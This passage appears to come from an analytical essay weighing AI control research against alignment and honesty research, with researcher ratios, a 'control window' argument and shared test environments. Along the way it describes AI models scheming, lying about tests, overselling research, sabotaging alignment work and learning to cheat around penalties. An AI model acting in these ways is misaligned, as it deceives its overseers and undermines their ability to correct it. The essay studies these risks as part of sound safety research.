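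The model also assumes that the two fields are equally neglected and equally tractable. This assumption hardly matters in the first row, because even eliminating the first risk would raise survival only to 1 percent. In the lower rows, it could easily determine which field deserves more effort.

The model's assumption that control has no effect on the second stage matters more. Control researchers hope that early AIs will do useful alignment work under supervision. If control also cut the second risk from 99 to 98.95 percent, its benefit would double. To match alignment, though, control would have to cut that risk to about 98.1 percent, nearly as large a reduction as the alignment money achieves directly.

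The commenter still wanted to spend billions on both. Even the smaller gain adds 1 in 2,000 to the chance that humanity survives. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 4 million lives on average, at $250 each. But this reasoning suits a donor who can afford everything worth funding. If each further billion doubled the odds again, a donor with a fixed budget should put about $10 billion into alignment before giving control anything. Researchers are closer to the donor with a fixed budget, since nobody can work full-time on both.

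A smaller risk can deserve more research effort if it is easier to work on. In 2026, Greenblatt guessed that about a third of the risk comes from schemers that appear before AIs make human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from later ones. He still recommended about 1.5 times as much effort on the earlier schemers, because he thought useful work on the later risk was significantly harder.

### Eight to one, or less

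Harris made a detailed case for alignment in a 2026 LessWrong post. The argument depends on what Harris calls the control window, the range of ability in which an AI could take over the world if control research hadn't been done, but can't because it has. Suppose an AI needs to score at least 200 on some scale to take over without control research, and good control raises that minimum to 225. The benefit of control is then whatever useful work people can get from AIs that score between 200 and 225. Alignment research also has a window, in which it keeps AIs from attempting a takeover at all.

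Harris expects the alignment window to be wider than the control window and to extend to more capable AIs. Control researchers face an opponent that is already capable enough to take over and gets cleverer with each new model. Alignment researchers struggle with training methods and data, and Harris expects those difficulties to grow more slowly. Greenblatt also thinks control eventually becomes infeasible, but he sees it as a way to reach AIs that people can trust. Harris replies that alignment can be a temporary measure too, and that people unfairly expect it to work on superintelligence without expecting the same of control.

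Harris also made rough estimates of how many people work in each field.

| | Established groups only | Including independents and students |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | 750 | 1,500 |
| Working on control | 40 | 100 |
| Working on alignment | 180 | 300 |

Harris summarises this as 5 to 6 percent on control and 20 to 25 percent on alignment, or roughly four alignment researchers for each control researcher. Harris judges control about a quarter as valuable as alignment, then doubles its value because so few people work on it. This still makes alignment twice as valuable, and Harris recommends a ratio of about 8 to 1. With 40 people in control at established groups, this would mean 320 in alignment instead of 180. Harris would take the extra 140 people from other fields, such as research on models' internal workings, and leave control at its present size.

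One reply proposed a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1, arguing that AI companies already want their next models to behave well, so outsiders who work on the same thing add less. Harris answered that his own ratio included the companies' researchers, and that if they worked at 16 to 1, everyone else should aim for a little over 5 to 1. Another commenter wanted an even lower ratio because control also helps with models that are only slightly misaligned. For example, if a model cheats in 10 percent of hard-to-oversee cases, monitoring and similar measures might cut that to 2 percent. Others pointed out that an AI too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research, so control matters before Harris's window opens.

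Companies have more incentive to fix some kinds of dishonesty than others. A customer who catches a coding agent lying about a test will complain, which gives the agent's developer a commercial reason to fix the problem. The developer gets no such complaints when an agent oversells research that nobody can check, so outside researchers probably add the most by working on honesty in those cases.

Supporters of control also argue that its progress is easier to measure. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on the field's second annual conference, gives the usual reason that experiments can test a model's abilities more easily than its motives. Harris objected that a model that is really scheming might behave differently from the people who imitate one in tests, and that its surroundings might differ from the test setting. A commenter replied that developers could repeat the tests in the actual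 setting once a dangerous model exists, so present work should prepare for that. Honesty research lacks this advantage in measurement on work that people can't judge.

The ratio is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about what counts as alignment. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *psa almost nobody is working on alignment*, classified most safety work as indirect, including control, evaluations and policy. They later revised the title to specify superintelligence and called the original unnecessarily provocative. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work and gave the study of how honesty generalises as an example. Others disagreed about whether making today's products more honest counts.

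If a quarter of alignment researchers worked on honesty, Harris's ratio of 8 alignment researchers to 1 control researcher would put twice as many people on honesty as on control. If only one in twenty did, control would have two and a half times as many people as honesty. Someone could therefore accept the ratio and still think honesty needs more people, or fewer.

### Whether control makes models adversarial

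Harris also raised the concern that treating AIs as enemies helps make them enemies. A commenter suggested this could happen through training data. Researchers impose intrusive controls on today's models, and accounts of this end up in the training data for later models. Those models learn that an AI assistant is the kind of character people distrust, and one of them acts like a villain when it gets the chance. If this is right, the harm comes from using control at all, so slightly reducing the number of control researchers wouldn't help. Harris didn't think the argument was strong enough to justify abandoning control.

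One critic replied that a model so easily influenced would be too fragile to be useful, so developers would train most of the problem away. The critic thought whatever remained would probably be cartoonish villainy that isn't very dangerous. Harris thought a model might instead imitate a very intelligent villain, or feel disrespected. The two largely agreed that developers have less drastic remedies than giving up control, such as dealing honestly with AIs and making clear how misaligned they actually think a model is.

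Neither side had experimental evidence. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on documents about how it should behave reduced its misconduct, so documents that treat AIs as suspects could plausibly increase it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, including descriptions of control measures in only one copy's training data, and comparing their behavior.

Whether a control measure damages trust may depend on the measure. Many employees can't delete their company's customer database, and few take this restriction as an accusation. Deceptive tests seem more likely to damage trust, but honesty researchers use them too. Wang and colleagues even trained models to lie to study lying, so moving researchers from control to honesty would not remove the problem.

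Another critic objected on moral grounds, fearing that control would become a vast system of surveillance and enslavement. A defender replied that the measures mostly frustrate an AI's wish to take over, and that people should also find out what AIs want and try to provide it, for example by preserving a model so they can compensate it later. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) includes such incentives among the ways developers can control an AI's options, since they can make good behaviour more attractive to the AI as well as block harmful options.

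### What is scarce

A ratio for dividing researchers between control and honesty is useful mainly if the field is short of researchers. The field is small. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and that six times as many did by 2025. Not everyone thinks more researchers would help. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough.

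As AI agents take over more of the research, the field will need computing power to run them and people who can judge the results. Xu expected AIs to automate control research more easily than alignment research, because control depends less on philosophically confusing questions. If he is right, people might do better to leave more routine control work to AIs and spend their own time on alignment questions that AIs answer badly. But people would need good controls in place before relying on untrusted AIs for this, so some of the control work can't wait.

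Labs' willingness to trade capability for safety may be even scarcer. The opening talk at *ControlConf 2026* raised the hypothesis that the field already has enough safety techniques and that labs are too reluctant to make this trade. The Hugging Face incident fits this hypothesis if known methods would have prevented it. AI as Normal Technology therefore calls for investment in usable tools and in organisational changes that get companies to adopt them, as well as in new control research.

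Suppose a lab will delay a release by one week for safety, and a thorough check takes four weeks. The lab won't run the check, so research that makes it more accurate but no faster will change nothing, while research that cuts it to a week could make a large difference. Under those conditions, the most valuable control work might be to reduce false alarms and computing costs. Honesty has some commercial appeal because customers want reports they can rely on, but a lab might hesitate to sell an agent that admits failure more often than its competitors' agents.

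OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some work after incidents, so they will accept at least short delays. Their willingness may also depend on their rivals. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement does not commit any company to slow down alone. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters more.

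Funders can also pay for efforts to slow AI down. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether that money would do more good in alignment. They exchanged and revised their statements in private, and by the end their positions were much closer.

### Work that serves both

A reader of Xu's post objected that most safety research doesn't belong to either control or alignment. Cutting a model's internet access is clearly control, and some methods of supervising a model's reasoning during training are clearly alignment. But the reader listed many methods that could be either, including models that criticise other models' work, tests for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, and research on drawing out what a model knows. A Redwood researcher agreed and suggested classifying the reasons for confidence instead. People might feel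 safe because an AI couldn't misbehave without getting caught, or because it wouldn't misbehave, and the same research can support both reasons.

That researcher still wanted about 20 percent of safety research, and perhaps 30 percent at AI companies, to focus on control that doesn't depend on looking inside the model. Another Redwood researcher later regretted concentrating so heavily on such methods. These methods make it easier to argue rigorously that a system is safe, but companies probably won't insist on rigorous arguments before deploying a model.

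Test environments are the easiest thing for control and honesty research to share. Suppose it costs $60,000 to build 100 realistic jobs with planted defects, and $10,000 to run either a test of the monitor or a test of the agents' reports. Two teams would spend $140,000 working separately, but $80,000 if they shared the jobs. They could also use the shared jobs to test the two methods together. Lee, Chen and Korbak got their best results from that combination.

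Lie detection can serve both strategies too. A monitor can use a lie detector to select reports for people to read, and a developer can use one to find dishonest reports and train the agent to write better ones. These uses can conflict. Christiano's lectures describe models that sometimes learned to cheat more cleverly when developers penalised cheating, so a lab's control and honesty teams would have to agree on which detectors to keep out of training.
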